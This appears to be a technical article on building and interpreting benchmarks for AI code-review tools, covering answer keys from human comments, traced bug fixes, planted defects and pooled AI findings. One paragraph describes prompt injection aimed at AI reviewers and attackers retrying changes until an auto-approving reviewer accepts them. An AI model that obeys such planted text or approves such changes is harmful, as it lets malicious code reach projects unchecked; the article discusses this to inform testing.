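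To judge whether a change does what its author says, a tool needs the pull request's description and any issue it refers to. The answer is clear if the description says that an export must include cancelled orders and the code leaves them out, but reasonable people may disagree if the description says only "improve exports". *More Effort or a Different Model?* gives this kind of ambiguity as a possible reason why reviewers named a defect and still accepted the change, since they may have thought that the issue did not require the behaviour.

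### A database query without a tenant check

Sometimes the correct answer depends entirely on code outside the diff. Suppose a business application stores invoices for many customer companies, known as tenants. A pull request adds a function that runs this query:

`SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = :invoice_id`

The query finds an invoice by its number but does not check which tenant owns it.

The same diff can be safe in one project and cause a serious leak in another. If every tenant has a separate database and the application connects to the right one before it runs any query, the missing check is harmless because the database contains only that tenant's invoices. If all tenants share one table and the function takes the invoice number from a web address, anyone with an account can change the number and read another company's invoices.

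A benchmark that shows a tool only the diff cannot test whether it understands the difference. A tool that always complains about missing tenant checks would be right about the second project and raise a false alarm in the first, and a tool that never complains would get the opposite result. To make the question fair, the case has to include:

- the code that calls the function, so the tool can find out who controls the invoice number
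- the design of the database, including whether tenants share a table
- the code or settings that choose the database connection, and any rule in the database that hides other tenants' rows
- the project's written policy on separating tenants, if it has one.

Some of these settings may not be in the repository, for example if another team manages the database. The builder then has to provide them in another form or leave out the case. If the settings are available, the builder can include both versions of the project as a pair and give credit only when the tool gets both right. This prevents a tool from scoring well by always giving the same answer.

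Even the whole changed file might not be enough, because the connection settings are probably in a different file. *AACR-Bench* criticizes an earlier benchmark for supplying only file-level context, which left it unable to test reasoning across files. Pereira and colleagues instead use a language model to remove bugs that a reviewer could not infer from the code change itself. That makes the remaining questions fairer, but it would probably exclude the tenant case.

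Companies may care a great deal about such cases. In *Review is the bottleneck now*, the backup company Rewind says it lets AI be the only reviewer for a limited set of low-risk changes but requires more than one reviewer for a change that affects the separation of tenants.

### Location, explanation, fixes and cost

A benchmark can also grade the quality of a comment about a real fault. Location is the simplest part to check, because software can compare the comment's file and line numbers with those in the answer key. Of the 580 issues in Qodo's key, 94% have an exact location. But a bug's cause and visible effect may be in different places, so the builder has to decide which locations to accept.

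A person or a judge model has to decide whether a review comment is useful. Pereira and colleagues measure a usefulness rate, the share of comments that identify the known bug or make another valid suggestion. Google's Gemini Code Assist had a usefulness rate of 78.0% but found only 8.1% of the known bugs. Two other systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini to write and then revise their reviews, each found about a third of the bugs, but their usefulness rates differed by 17 percentage points. A team that measured only usefulness or only bug detection would have a poor idea of the other.

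A review comment can also be clear without being useful, because a developer may understand it and still not know what to do about it. GitLab notes that Qodo's test checks whether a tool identified the issue, but not whether the tool clearly explained how to fix it.

A suggested fix is easier to test. The harness can apply it, build the program and run the tests, including one that fails because of the original bug. Among benchmarks for revising code after a review, Khan and colleagues found none that reported how often the revised code built or passed its tests. Most compared the text of the revision with the developers' own, which can give a high score to code that does not run.

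Whether developers accept a fix is a separate question from whether it works. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined review conversations from 300 open-source projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of those from people. Some of the rejected suggestions may have worked but been unnecessary.

Cost and delay are the most objective measures, provided the tester records the model, its effort setting and the size of the change. Deciding how much a missed bug matters is harder. A team that merges dozens of small changes a day may prefer a 30-second review that misses more, while a bank changing its payment code could easily justify a review that takes 20 minutes and costs $25.

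### The parts of review that benchmarks leave out

All of these measurements concern a tool's response to a particular pull request. Khan and colleagues survey code-review research more broadly and divide it into five domains and 18 tasks.

| Domain | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Prioritisation and selection | Deciding what to review first; predicting whether a change needs review or will be accepted |
| Understanding the change | Finding related changes; analysing impact; splitting up large changes; visualising changes |
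| Peer review | Locating issues; writing comments; classifying issues; identifying refactoring; predicting defects; detecting security problems |
| Assessing the review | Judging comment quality; checking that code matches its description or rules; summarising discussion; analysing tone |
| Refining the code | Revising it in response to comments; refactoring it |

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does.

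The balance among these domains has shifted since researchers began using large language models. Of the 60 older datasets, 16 tested some form of understanding the change as a separate task, compared with only one of the 31 newer datasets. None of the newer ones separately tests whether a model can recognize that a pull request mixes unrelated changes and should be split, or predict which other parts of the system a change will affect. The newer datasets also lack the two refactoring tasks.

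A model may need some of these skills to find a bug, so the newer benchmarks test them indirectly. But if a tool misses a bug, you can't tell from its score whether it failed to follow the effects of the change or followed them and drew the wrong conclusion. And if a tool correctly advises the author to split a pull request into three, that advice may earn no credit or even count as a false alarm, because the answer key lists only faults in particular lines.

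The survey ends in 2025, but the main benchmarks published since also focus on comments on individual pull requests. That is reasonable for testing a product that only writes comments. Khan and colleagues ask benchmark builders to justify excluding other tasks, and suggest ways to test some of the missing ones. For example, a benchmark could check a model's predictions of what a change will affect against the project's records of dependencies between components.

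The public benchmarks described so far also largely leave out deliberately harmful changes. They consist mainly of accidental mistakes and imitations of them, such as the bugs Qodo planted, which resemble errors an honest programmer might make. GitLab found that none of the six datasets it compared tested resistance to attack, and it plans to write three to five cases with prompt injection, meaning text in the code or its comments that tries to give the AI reviewer instructions. A malicious contributor might also hide a way into the system in ordinary-looking code, without including any message to the reviewer.

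Recall on accidental bugs poorly predicts how a tool would handle either attack. An attacker can try several versions of a change on the same commercial reviewer and submit the one that passes. If that reviewer can approve pull requests by itself, no person will see the change before it is merged.

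## Building an answer key from human reviews and past bugs

A project's history can supply an answer key through review comments, which record faults people noticed before merging a change, and later bug fixes, which reveal faults they missed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, used both sources from the same group of popular open-source projects. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, shows how much of this data is usable.

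### Starting from review comments

The procedure has five steps:

1. **Collect the comments.** The builder downloads the review comments on merged pull requests, along with the replies and the author's later revisions. Some builders use only reviewers whose judgement they trust.
2. **Discard comments that report no fault.** These include requests for information, trivial suggestions, bot messages and authors' notes on their own code. The replies matter here, because the author may have shown that the reviewer was mistaken.
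3. **Keep issues that someone else can verify.** The change itself must have introduced the issue, and the comment must be specific enough to check. A comment such as "same problem here" has to be rewritten so that it makes sense alone.
4. **Freeze the code as the reviewer saw it.** By the time of the merge, the author has usually fixed the fault. The tool should therefore receive the version the reviewer commented on, without the later commits or the discussion, which would give away the answer.
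5. **Have people check each entry against the code.**

LangChain, a company that makes software for building AI agents, followed a similar procedure for its ReviewBench. (GitHub has a different benchmark with the same name.) Hollon (2026) explains in *Evaluating code review agents with ReviewBench* that the company first considered using its trusted reviewers' comments directly as the answer key, but too many were questions or minor quibbles. It then had a language model flag weak candidates, and staff reviewed the rest by hand. This left 59 tasks with 64 issues, all from the code of one LangChain product. Each task includes the full repository and a local imitation of GitHub that serves a saved copy of the pull request, so changes to the live page can't affect the test.

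Many of the issues depend on the project's own rules. For example, one query fetched and deleted a record by its ID alone, without a tenant check. Another pull request dropped a filter when it moved an existing function to a new interface. A reviewer would notice the missing filter only by comparing the old code with the new.

The best runs found about 30% of the issues. LangChain gave every model the same basic harness, without special instructions for code review, and a better prompt later improved one model's score. Most of the findings were valid, including many that matched nothing in the key. ReviewBench counts these unmatched findings as correct when calculating precision if the code supports them.

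### Noise in review comments

Researchers have measured the kind of noise LangChain ran into, mostly using the 2022 CodeReviewer dataset. In *Too Noisy To Learn*, Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025) examined 270 of its comments and counted one as valid only if the reviewer clearly asked for an improvement to the code. They rejected 98, or 36%. For example, they classed "Why do we have this flag?" as noise and a suggestion for simplifying a particular line as valid.

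Even this basic distinction was difficult. On the first 50 comments, two annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa rose to 0.83 after they discussed their differences.

Other estimates of the noise vary with the criteria. *Code Review Automation* (2024) classed about 25% of the examples it inspected from several datasets as noise. *DeepCRCEval* (2024) set a much higher standard and accepted only 8% of CodeReviewer's comments as ideal reference answers. It also found that 46% of the comments were questions. Liu and colleagues rejected only 36%, so some questions probably met their definition of a valid comment. Reviewers often phrase an objection as a polite question, such as "could this be null?", so a filter that removes every question will also remove comments that identify real faults.

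The most recent count is higher than Liu and colleagues' count. In *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026) found that 184 of 383 CodeReviewer comments, or 48%, were unsuitable for teaching a model to review a diff.

| Why the comment was unsuitable | Number |
|---|---|
| Asks for clarification without suggesting a change | 56 |
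| Depends on information missing from the diff | 44 |
| Describes or acknowledges something | 32 |
| Has an unclear meaning | 20 |
| Refers to another line in the same file | 14 |
| Discusses the pull request without asking for a change | 9 |
| Expresses doubt about whether there is a problem | 5 |
| Other reasons | 4 |

For 61 of these comments, the problem was that CodeReviewer supplies only a fragment of the change. A benchmark that provides the whole repository could keep most of them. Without those 61, the unsuitable share falls to 32%, close to the figure from Liu and colleagues.

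All of these studies dealt at least partly with training data. The same noise in an answer key directly lowers scores, because a tool loses recall whenever it doesn't ask a pointless question that a human once asked.

Language models can remove only some of the noise. Liu and colleagues found that between 66% and 85% of the comments their models accepted were valid, depending on the model and the prompt. Centellas-Claros and colleagues gave two models detailed descriptions of the unsuitable types, but this made little difference. Both studies used models that are now old. Yang and colleagues used newer ones and refined their filters over several weeks, then examined 40 of the resulting bugs, drawn from both comments and later fixes. They judged 37 to be real faults that a reviewer could have detected. In a sample this small, the true share could be as low as 80%, so people still need to check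 the entries.

### What reviewers miss and where they disagree

Cleaning the comments doesn't add the faults nobody mentioned. *RippleGUItester* (2026) examines 97,347 pull requests that Firefox's developers merged between May 2019 and January 2025. The project's bug tracker links 11,910 of them (12.2%) to bugs they introduced, even though they had gone through code review and automated tests. The real share is probably higher, because some bugs remain undiscovered and others were never linked to the change that caused them.

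Comments can also reflect a reviewer's taste. SWR-Bench treats a comment as correct if the developer changed the code in response, but Yang and colleagues point out that developers accept some unhelpful comments for social reasons. For example, a developer may rename a variable because that is easier than arguing with a senior colleague.

Reviewers also disagree. In METR's study, maintainers who did not know which changes people had written accepted only 68% of the human-written ones that their projects had already merged. These changes were uncontroversial and averaged about 17 lines. When the maintainers rated how close each change was to being ready to merge, the human-written ones averaged about 90%, and around 85% of them scored at least 80%. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about finishing touches rather than whether the code basically works.

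Some of the disagreement may also come from the study's design. The maintainers reviewed old code without their usual automated checks, although METR told them the changes had passed tests. A benchmark builder can reduce the effect of such disagreements by asking a second person whether each issue deserved to be raised, and by leaving style issues out of the answer key.

### Starting from a later bug fix

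The other procedure starts with a bug that developers have already confirmed and fixed:

1. **Choose a fix** that has a clear report of the faulty behaviour.
2. **Trace the fault to the change that introduced it.** For each line that the fix removed or altered, a command called `git blame` names the commit that last changed it. The project's records then show which pull request the commit came from.
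3. **Check that this pull request really caused the bug.**
4. **Confirm that a reviewer could have seen it then.** The fault must be apparent from the change, the rest of the code and the documentation that existed at the time. If the code failed only because an outside library changed a year later, the reviewer missed nothing.
5. **Restore the repository to its state at the time of review** and remove its later history.

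A bug in yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, passes the fourth step. *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request meant to fix downloads of Vimeo videos embedded in Patreon posts. The pull request added a check that each video's address worked. But the code first converted the address into a special form that the checking function could not read, so the check always failed and working videos stopped downloading. The reviewer could have discovered this by reading the two functions, both of which already existed.

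Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to SWE-bench, which already pairs bug reports with their fixes, to build *CR-Bench*. They published the first version in March and CR-Bench-v2 in November. They keep a case only if the altered lines can be traced to exactly one pull request, and they use a language model to remove unsuitable bugs. These filters reduce SWE-bench's 2,294 cases to 584. CR-Bench-Verified is a smaller set of 174 cases drawn from the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, which people had checked for the original coding task. It covers only 11 Python projects, and 63 of its cases come from the web framework Django.

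The March paper defines a detectable bug as one that a reviewer could reasonably have found by inspecting the logic, testing boundary values or checking how the code uses an interface. The filter in the November version doesn't test this very well. Pereira and colleagues give the model the bug report and the later fix, then ask whether more careful review of an earlier change might have prevented the bug. They don't give it the pull request for that earlier change, so it can't check whether the fault was visible there.

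CR-Bench-v2 reports two measures:

detection rate = cases where at least one comment identifies the known bug / all cases

usefulness rate = (comments that identify the known bug + other valid suggestions) / all comments

Suppose a tool writes 40 comments on 10 pull requests that contain 10 known bugs in total. Four comments identify known bugs, but two of these describe the same bug, so the tool has found 3 of the 10 bugs. Twenty make other valid suggestions, and 16 are wrong or useless. The detection rate is 3/10, or 30%, and the usefulness rate is (4 + 20)/40, or 60%.

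The two best systems, which used GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, criticised and revised their own reviews. Without this step, GPT-5-mini's detection rate on the 174 verified cases fell from 33.7% to 23.4%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 33.0% to 28.9%. With it, both systems found nearly half of the high-severity bugs but only about a quarter of the medium-severity ones.

These systems worked only from the diff and the pull request's description. They could not open other files or run the code, so their scores probably understate what an agent with repository access can do.

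Newer models also do much better. Agents in CRBugBench can explore the repository, and a bug counts as found if it is among the five findings the agent ranks as most severe. Claude Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after the merge, while GPT-5-mini found 33.4%, almost the same as its best score on CR-Bench-v2. The two benchmarks have different cases and rules, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, these scores suggest that the "one-third" result reflects the models Pereira and colleagues tested rather than a general limit on AI reviewers.

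### When tracing blames the wrong change

The SZZ algorithm, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, traces a bug through the last change to each line. It often identifies the wrong change, because the last person to change a line may only have reformatted it.

An example in CR-Bench-v2 may have this problem. The known bug could make Django crash when it deleted a database index. The benchmark attributes the bug to a pull request that also changed the login code, and an AI reviewer's comment on that pull request mentions set literals and dict comprehensions "used throughout this PR". The pull request therefore seems to be a general tidying of Python syntax, which could have changed lines near the faulty code without causing the bug. If so, the benchmark penalises tools for missing a bug that the pull request did not introduce.

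*SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) tested four tracing tools in nine configurations on 279 small artificial project histories with known answers. One tool, PyDriller, got 161 right. Always picking the second commit got 160 right, including many that PyDriller got wrong. Because the histories are artificial, these totals don't measure the tools' accuracy on real projects, but the results show which kinds of bug the tools fail to trace.

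The clearest failure was on bugs caused by omitting or deleting something, where no configuration solved any of the 17 cases. In 14 of them, the fix only added code, which left no altered line to trace. Missing checks are a common fault in code review, and the usual repair is to add one, so an answer key that depends on tracing will contain too few of these bugs.

Tracing can also miss one of the changes when two jointly cause a fault. In one of the artificial histories, two commits each wrote part of a faulty condition, and the usual method found only the later one. CR-Bench requires that a bug lead to a single pull request, but this case would still pass because the trace returns only one.

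Such problems are common in real code. Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentSZZ* that 17.47% of the bug fixes in a Linux kernel dataset have no removed or altered lines to trace, and that in another 7.20% the bug came from a different file. The best earlier method found only 55% of the commits that introduced bugs in this dataset. Lyu and colleagues instead let an AI agent search the project's history, which raised F1 by up to 27.2% over that method.

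A safer approach is to use cases where developers identified the cause of the bug. Since 2013, Linux developers have labelled bug fixes with the commit that introduced the bug, and *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) describes a collection of 76,046 such pairs. Developers know their own code better than outside researchers do, and *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023) acknowledges that researchers may misjudge where a bug originated. Fu and colleagues also required explicit evidence from developers for each faulty pull request in their benchmark, and then reproduced the bugs. These requirements made the benchmark smaller, with only 77 faulty pull requests and 77 clean changes.

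Yang and colleagues traced bugs automatically and used a language model to check the results. The model rejected 432 of the 1,168 traced bugs (37%). The table shows what remained after each stage of building CRBugBench.

| Stage | From review comments | From later fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw material | 1,436,120 comment threads | 195,075 pull requests that appeared to fix something |
| After simple rules | 472,039 threads | 57,725 fixes with a detailed bug report |
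| After sampling | 8,639 threads | Up to 200 fixes per project |
| After a model removed items that were not bugs | 865 bugs | 10,784 fixes |
| After tracing | Not needed | 8,846 bugs |
| After keeping the 12 strongest traces per project | Not needed | 1,168 bugs |
| After a model checked the traces | Not needed | 736 bugs |
| After removing poor bug reports | Not needed | 689 bugs |
| Final benchmark | 500 cases | 500 cases |

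Only a tenth of the sampled comment threads described a bug suitable for the benchmark. A company that wants 100 cases from its own reviews may therefore need to examine about 1,000 threads, even after simple rules have removed the obviously useless ones.

### Published vulnerabilities

Public records of security flaws save some of this work, because someone has already confirmed and classified each flaw. DeepSource took its 165 vulnerabilities from a collection maintained by the Open Source Security Foundation. Jai lists three conditions for including a case: the code from before and after the fix had to be available, the record had to include the type of weakness, and the affected files had to be under 1,000 lines long.

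None of these conditions requires the builder to find the pull request that introduced the flaw. This avoids mistakes in tracing, but makes the test less like a real review, where the flaw arrives as part of other work. The limit on file length kept running costs down, but may also have made the test easier by leaving out flaws in long, complicated files. Because the key covers only security, a high score doesn't mean a tool is good at finding ordinary bugs.

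*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) builds some of its security cases from incomplete fixes. Each starts with a security patch that developers later had to extend because a related route into the system was still open. The test uses the code as it stood between the two patches. These cases are hard for a reviewer because the change does improve security and its description may be honest. One part of the benchmark has 19 faulty pull requests, mined from project histories, and six harmless ones. Other cases are reconstructed from public security advisories, and the projects may never have used the vulnerable versions.

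### One known bug per case

An answer key made from past bugs usually contains one bug per pull request. Jai criticises Greptile's benchmark for this, because it tests whether a tool can find one preselected issue, not whether it can find everything wrong with a change. CR-Bench has the same limitation, so its detection rate is a reasonable measure of how often a tool finds the known bugs, but not of what share of all the bugs in those pull requests it finds.

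The effect on precision is worse. The March version of CR-Bench divided the number of comments that identified the known bug by the total number of comments. In the example above, precision would be 4/40, or 10%, even though 24 of the 40 comments were worthwhile. A tool could improve its score by not reporting other real bugs. The usefulness rate removes this penalty, but a judge model or a person must then decide, without an answer key, whether each additional comment is valid.

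Builders can make the key more complete by combining sources. If a pull request has both substantial review comments and a bug that appeared later, the key can include all of them. The key will still have gaps, but tools can get credit for more of what they find.

### How to read a low score against human comments

A recall of 30% on ReviewBench means that the tool found 30% of the issues that LangChain's reviewers had raised and its staff had later confirmed as real. This is good evidence that the tool, as configured, could not replace those reviewers on that code, because it missed the other 70%, which they had considered important enough to mention.

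It does not mean that 70% of the tool's comments were wrong, because it doesn't measure precision. It also doesn't show that the tool did worse than another human reviewer would have. The original reviewers would score 100% because their comments are the answer key. METR's results suggest that a colleague who reviewed the same code independently would miss some of their points and raise others. To find out what a good human score is, the builder would have to give the cases to new reviewers and score them the same way. Hollon reports no such comparison.

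Yang and colleagues do compare people with AI, but their human score has a similar weakness. They report that human reviewers caught 50% of the bugs in CRBugBench, compared with 71.9% for Claude Opus 5. They took half the cases from review comments, where people had found every bug, and half from later fixes, where people had missed every bug, so the human score had to be 50%. They note that their pipeline produced roughly equal numbers of each, but those numbers also depend on how many cases they sampled and how strictly they filtered them.

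A low score may also reflect missing knowledge of the project. Yang and colleagues built another 800 cases from two large private repositories at one company, and the agents performed up to 25.5% worse on them. Only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% of the public ones, which accounted for about a fifth of the performance gap. ReviewBench also comes from a private product with its own conventions, so a team with a low score on such a test should check whether the tool had access to the relevant rules before concluding that it reasons badly.

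How much a low score matters depends on whether people will keep reviewing the code. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. A company planning to remove human review needs both figures, because the tool would have to catch both kinds of bug on its own. If people will still read every change, the 64.2% is more useful, since it measures what the tool could add.

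## Building an answer key from planted defects and pooled AI findings

Old review comments and bug fixes yield few usable cases for the work involved, and answer keys built from them leave out faults that nobody has noticed. Benchmark builders can add more faults to the key by planting them in sound code, or by pooling: running several AI reviewers on real code and keeping the findings that prove valid. Planted faults may not resemble natural ones, and a pooled key can favour the tools whose findings went into it.

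### How to plant a fault

Suppose a merged pull request keeps product details in a cache, a temporary store for quick access, for five minutes. The cache expects the time in milliseconds, so the code passes 300,000. A builder can turn this pull request into a test case in five steps:

1. **Choose a change that seems sound.** Nobody should have reverted it or had to fix it soon after the merge.
2. **Insert the fault.** The builder replaces 300,000 with 300, as if the programmer had been thinking in seconds. Product details now expire after 0.3 seconds.
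3. **Check that the fault is real.** A test can store a product and read it back from the cache one second later. It should pass on the original code and fail on the altered version.
4. **Check that a reviewer could see it.** The repository must contain something that reveals the unit, such as the cache's own code. The builder also has to remove anything that gives the answer away, including any earlier commit that still contains the correct number.
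5. **Record the file, the line and a description of the fault.**

The original pull request can then serve as the clean version for comparison. A tool that recognizes the defect should flag the expiry time in the altered version but not in the original.

Planting can also supply faults that are hard to recover from a project's history. The tracing tools in SZZBench failed on every bug caused by an omission or deletion, but a benchmark builder can create a missing-check bug by deleting a check and recording where it was. According to Qodo, CodeRabbit also uses planted errors to test new models, on a set of 25 difficult pull requests that each contain an error of a known type.

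### Qodo's benchmark

The largest vendor benchmark made this way is Qodo's, with 580 issues in 100 pull requests from eight projects. Qodo chose pull requests that changed at least three files and between 50 and 15,000 lines, and excluded any that developers had reverted or immediately followed with a fix. A language model then planted the rule violations and one to three functional bugs per pull request. The bugs included logic errors, poor error handling and race conditions, which depend on the timing of events.

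Qodo checked every altered pull request twice and added any faults it noticed in the original code to the answer key. GitLab counted 271 rule violations among the key's 580 issues, which leaves 309 others. The model could have planted at most 300 functional bugs, so at least nine of the 309 were probably in the code already.

Qodo opened the pull requests in copies of the full projects and ran each product on its default settings. A judge model gave credit only for inline comments that described the right fault and pointed to the right place. Qodo's own tool came first with an F1 of 60.1%. The company reported two configurations of its tool, one limited to issues that clearly needed action and the other designed to find as many issues as possible. Both had a higher F1 than any rival, but Qodo ran each rival in only one configuration, and some might have scored better in another.

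Several rivals had high precision but very low recall. Qodo considers low recall the more serious weakness, because a vendor can filter out weak findings afterwards but can't recover bugs the tool never found. This is a reasonable argument for measuring recall before any filtering, but a weaker one for preferring the tool with more comments, since a filter that removes false alarms usually removes some correct findings too.

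Qodo's later guide lists the method, the scoring rules and the tools' reviews among what it has published, but not the list of planted faults, whose absence Jai had criticised. But GitLab has reported the types and locations of the 580 issues, so at least one outside company seems to have obtained the list.

### How planted faults may differ from natural ones

Planting defects makes it much easier to produce many cases, because the builder needs only sound pull requests and doesn't have to sift through old comments and fixes. The builder can also choose how many defects of each type to include. GitLab considered Qodo's procedure more useful than Qodo's data, and recommended using the procedure on GitLab's own projects to build a new set. A company could do the same with its private code, which would also test the tools on the company's own rules.

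The main doubt is whether planted bugs are realistic. Jai objects that there is no evidence they are as varied or subtle as the ones programmers write, and Qodo acknowledges that its own may not match natural bugs perfectly. GitLab adds that bugs written by one language model may have patterns that other models consistently catch, which would make scores too high, or consistently miss, which would make them too low. Neither Jai nor GitLab measured the effect, but experiments on hardware code suggest that artificial bugs can distort results.

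A builder could test for this by including natural faults from the same projects and scoring them separately. If the tools rank in the same order on both sets, the planted faults are probably good enough for comparing tools, even if all the scores are too high. If the order changes, the builder should not use the planted faults to choose a product.

The number of faults matters as well as their type. Qodo's pull requests contain an average of 5.8 known issues, which is probably far more than a typical pull request from an experienced team. Suppose a tool finds half the faults in any change and always adds two false alarms. With 5.8 faults per pull request, it makes 2.9 correct findings and its precision is 2.9/4.9, or 59%. With one fault per pull request, its precision is 0.5/2.5, or 20%. The tool is equally good in both cases, but a buyer who saw only the first score would expect a much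 smaller share of useless comments than developers would get.

Recall on the planted faults in Qodo's benchmark can be measured exactly, while precision is less certain. GitLab says that both can be measured exactly because every defect is known, but Qodo's rules count as a false alarm any correct report of a natural fault that Qodo's checks missed.

GitLab also criticises the benchmark for supplying diffs without the full repository. This criticism seems mistaken, since Qodo opened the pull requests in complete copies of the projects. GitLab's related point, that most of the planted faults are confined to one file, is stronger. When a model can insert a fault by editing a few lines, a reviewer can usually find it by reading those lines, so planting probably produces too few problems like the missing tenant check, where the reviewer has to consider code elsewhere.

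### Pooling the findings of several reviewers

A pooled key starts with unaltered pull requests. The builder runs several AI reviewers on each pull request, merges findings that describe the same problem, and has people or a judge model label each finding as valid or invalid. The valid findings become the answer key, often along with comments from the original human reviewers.

The reason for using several reviewers is that each one misses some faults. 송 (2026), in *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다*, a Korean news article, gives the calculation GitHub used when it redesigned Copilot's reviewer. If each of n independent reviewers has a probability p of finding a bug, the probability that at least one of them finds it is:

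1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 60%, two reviewers have an 84% chance of finding the bug between them, and three have a 94% chance.

Real reviewers are not fully independent. A model that always finds the same six out of ten faults also averages 60%, but running it three times still finds only 60%. GitHub found that repeating the same reviewer brought smaller gains after the third run, because training biases make each model keep missing certain bugs. A builder should therefore pool findings from different models instead of running one model many times.

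Even different models miss many of the same problems. On c-CRAB, whose answer key comes from human comments, all the AI reviewers together passed only about 40% of the tests, and the best one alone passed 32.1%. An answer key made only from the AI findings would have left out most of what the human reviewers asked for.

After merging the findings, the builder has to decide which to keep. A simple rule is to count how many reviewers reported each problem. GitHub illustrates its weakness with a pull request much like 송's example above. Three AI reviewers examined a change to a product cache. All three noticed that the expiry time was in the wrong unit, and two noticed that the cache kept the old details after someone renamed a product. One warned that the program would crash if a product didn't exist, but code in an unchanged file already handled that case.

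| Reviewers who must agree | Findings kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both bugs and the false alarm | 67% | 100% |
| 2 | Both bugs | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | The wrong unit | 100% | 50% |

Two votes is the right threshold here, but nobody could know that without checking the findings. An agent that opened the unchanged file could reject the false alarm and keep both bugs, however many votes each received. GitHub uses this example to explain how Copilot combines its reviewers' comments, and the same reasoning applies to an answer key. Whoever judges the findings needs access to the whole repository, though a judge model can still make mistakes even then.

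Entelligence used voting for its test of 67 bugs. According to Jai, three leading language models wrote reviews independently, Entelligence kept the issues that a majority had reported, and its staff then validated them. The staff could remove false entries but could not restore real bugs that the vote had eliminated, which would mostly have been the difficult ones. If three models work independently and each has a probability p of finding a bug, the probability that at least two find it is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which falls as p falls.

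| Chance that each model finds the bug | Chance that at least one finds it | Chance that at least two find it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 97.2% |
| 60% | 93.6% | 64.8% |
| 30% | 65.7% | 21.6% |

A majority vote among AI models keeps nearly all the easy bugs in the answer key but drops almost four-fifths of the hard ones. Tools therefore score higher on this key than they would on a complete one, especially if they use one of the models that voted.

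Having people check every finding avoids this problem, but it takes time. In *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*, Pogorelec (2026) mentions that the company Forescout searched networking software for security flaws. The automated analysis took about 10 hours and produced 312 distinct candidates. Validating them took another 80 hours, about 15 minutes each, and confirmed 99. Ordinary review comments are probably quicker to check than security flaws, but judging them is still likely the slowest part of building a pooled key. The 80 engineers on the Nanjing University and Alibaba benchmark had to judge 2,145 comments from AI reviewers running on six models.

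### GitHub's ReviewBench

GitHub released its own ReviewBench in October 2026. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes its answer key as "multi-source ground truth", meaning that the entries come from more than one kind of reviewer. The benchmark has 219 pull requests, reportedly from 187 repositories and in 19 programming languages. If those numbers are right, at least 155 of the repositories supplied only one pull request. No single project's habits can affect the result much, unlike in the vendor tests that all rely on the same five projects.

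A news item written by an AI reporter gives a breakdown of the 2,623 valid findings in the key. Readers should check the exact numbers against GitHub's repository before relying on them.

| Source | Valid findings | Share of the key |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's Copilot reviewer | 1,185 | 45.2% |
| Human reviewers | 39 | 1.5% |
| All other sources | 1,399 | 53.3% |

This is about 12 findings per pull request, compared with 5.8 in Qodo's benchmark and 1.3 in c-CRAB. A larger key reduces the risk that a tool loses marks for reporting a real fault that isn't in the key. But people contributed so few of the findings that a tool could miss all of theirs and still have a recall of 98.5%. The overall score therefore measures how well a tool finds what other AI reviewers find, and is almost no help in judging whether it would notice what a human colleague would.

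Copilot's share raises a different problem, because GitHub also uses the benchmark to test Copilot. The share alone doesn't prove that the key is unfair. Copilot may have supplied 45% of the findings because it reviews code well, because it writes more comments, or because GitHub ran it more often than the others. The key's fairness also depends heavily on how many of the 1,185 findings only Copilot made, since the rest would have been in the key without it.

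Validating the entries more carefully would not remove the advantage, because even if all 2,623 were real faults, the key could still contain too many of the kinds Copilot tends to notice. A validation rate measures the share of entries that are correct, not how many faults the key is missing or which tools tend to find them.

GitHub has since used ReviewBench, together with live experiments, to develop three versions of Copilot's reviewer. Pogorelec reports that in one benchmark comparison, with a budget of $3 per review, the best single-model setup caught 61.3% of the critical bugs, while a combination of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught 66.2%. Because this compares possible designs for one product, the origin of the answer key matters less than it would in a ranking of Copilot against its competitors. It could still matter if Copilot was running on one of these models, or a closely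 related one, when it supplied findings for the key.

Using such a key for development also risks favoring new versions of Copilot that find the same faults as the old one. A version that finds different but equally serious faults will appear worse, because many of its findings won't be in the key. GitHub's live experiments give some protection against this, since they didn't depend on the same 219 cases and covered 1.4 million pull requests for the two cheaper versions.

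### When a tool's own findings are in the key

A small example shows the size of the advantage. An answer key has 100 issues, and tool A found 45 of them when the builder was making the key. Other reviewers, including tool B, also found 15 of those 45. The builder then reruns both tools and scores them against the finished key. AI reviewers don't give the same answers every time, so A misses some of the issues it found the first time.

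| Who found the issues when the builder made the key | Issues | Found by A in the test | Found by B in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| A and at least one other reviewer | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Only B | 20 | 5 | 16 |
| Other reviewers, with or without B | 35 | 17 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 58 | 49 |

A finds 36 of the 45 issues it supplied (80%) but only 22 of the other 55 (40%), so its recall on the full key is 58%. If the builder removes the 45 issues A supplied, its recall falls to 40%.

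The 40% is not A's true recall either, because the 55 remaining issues are the ones A missed the first time and are therefore likely to be unusually hard for A. Removing A's earlier findings also discards the 15 issues that other reviewers found independently, which would have been in the key without A. If A is better than the others at finding faults, the 30 issues that only A found are part of the evidence.

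Removing only A's issues also unfairly moves B ahead of A, even though neither tool's comments have changed. B's recall rises from 49% to 62% (34/55), partly because the 20 issues that only B found are still in the answer key.

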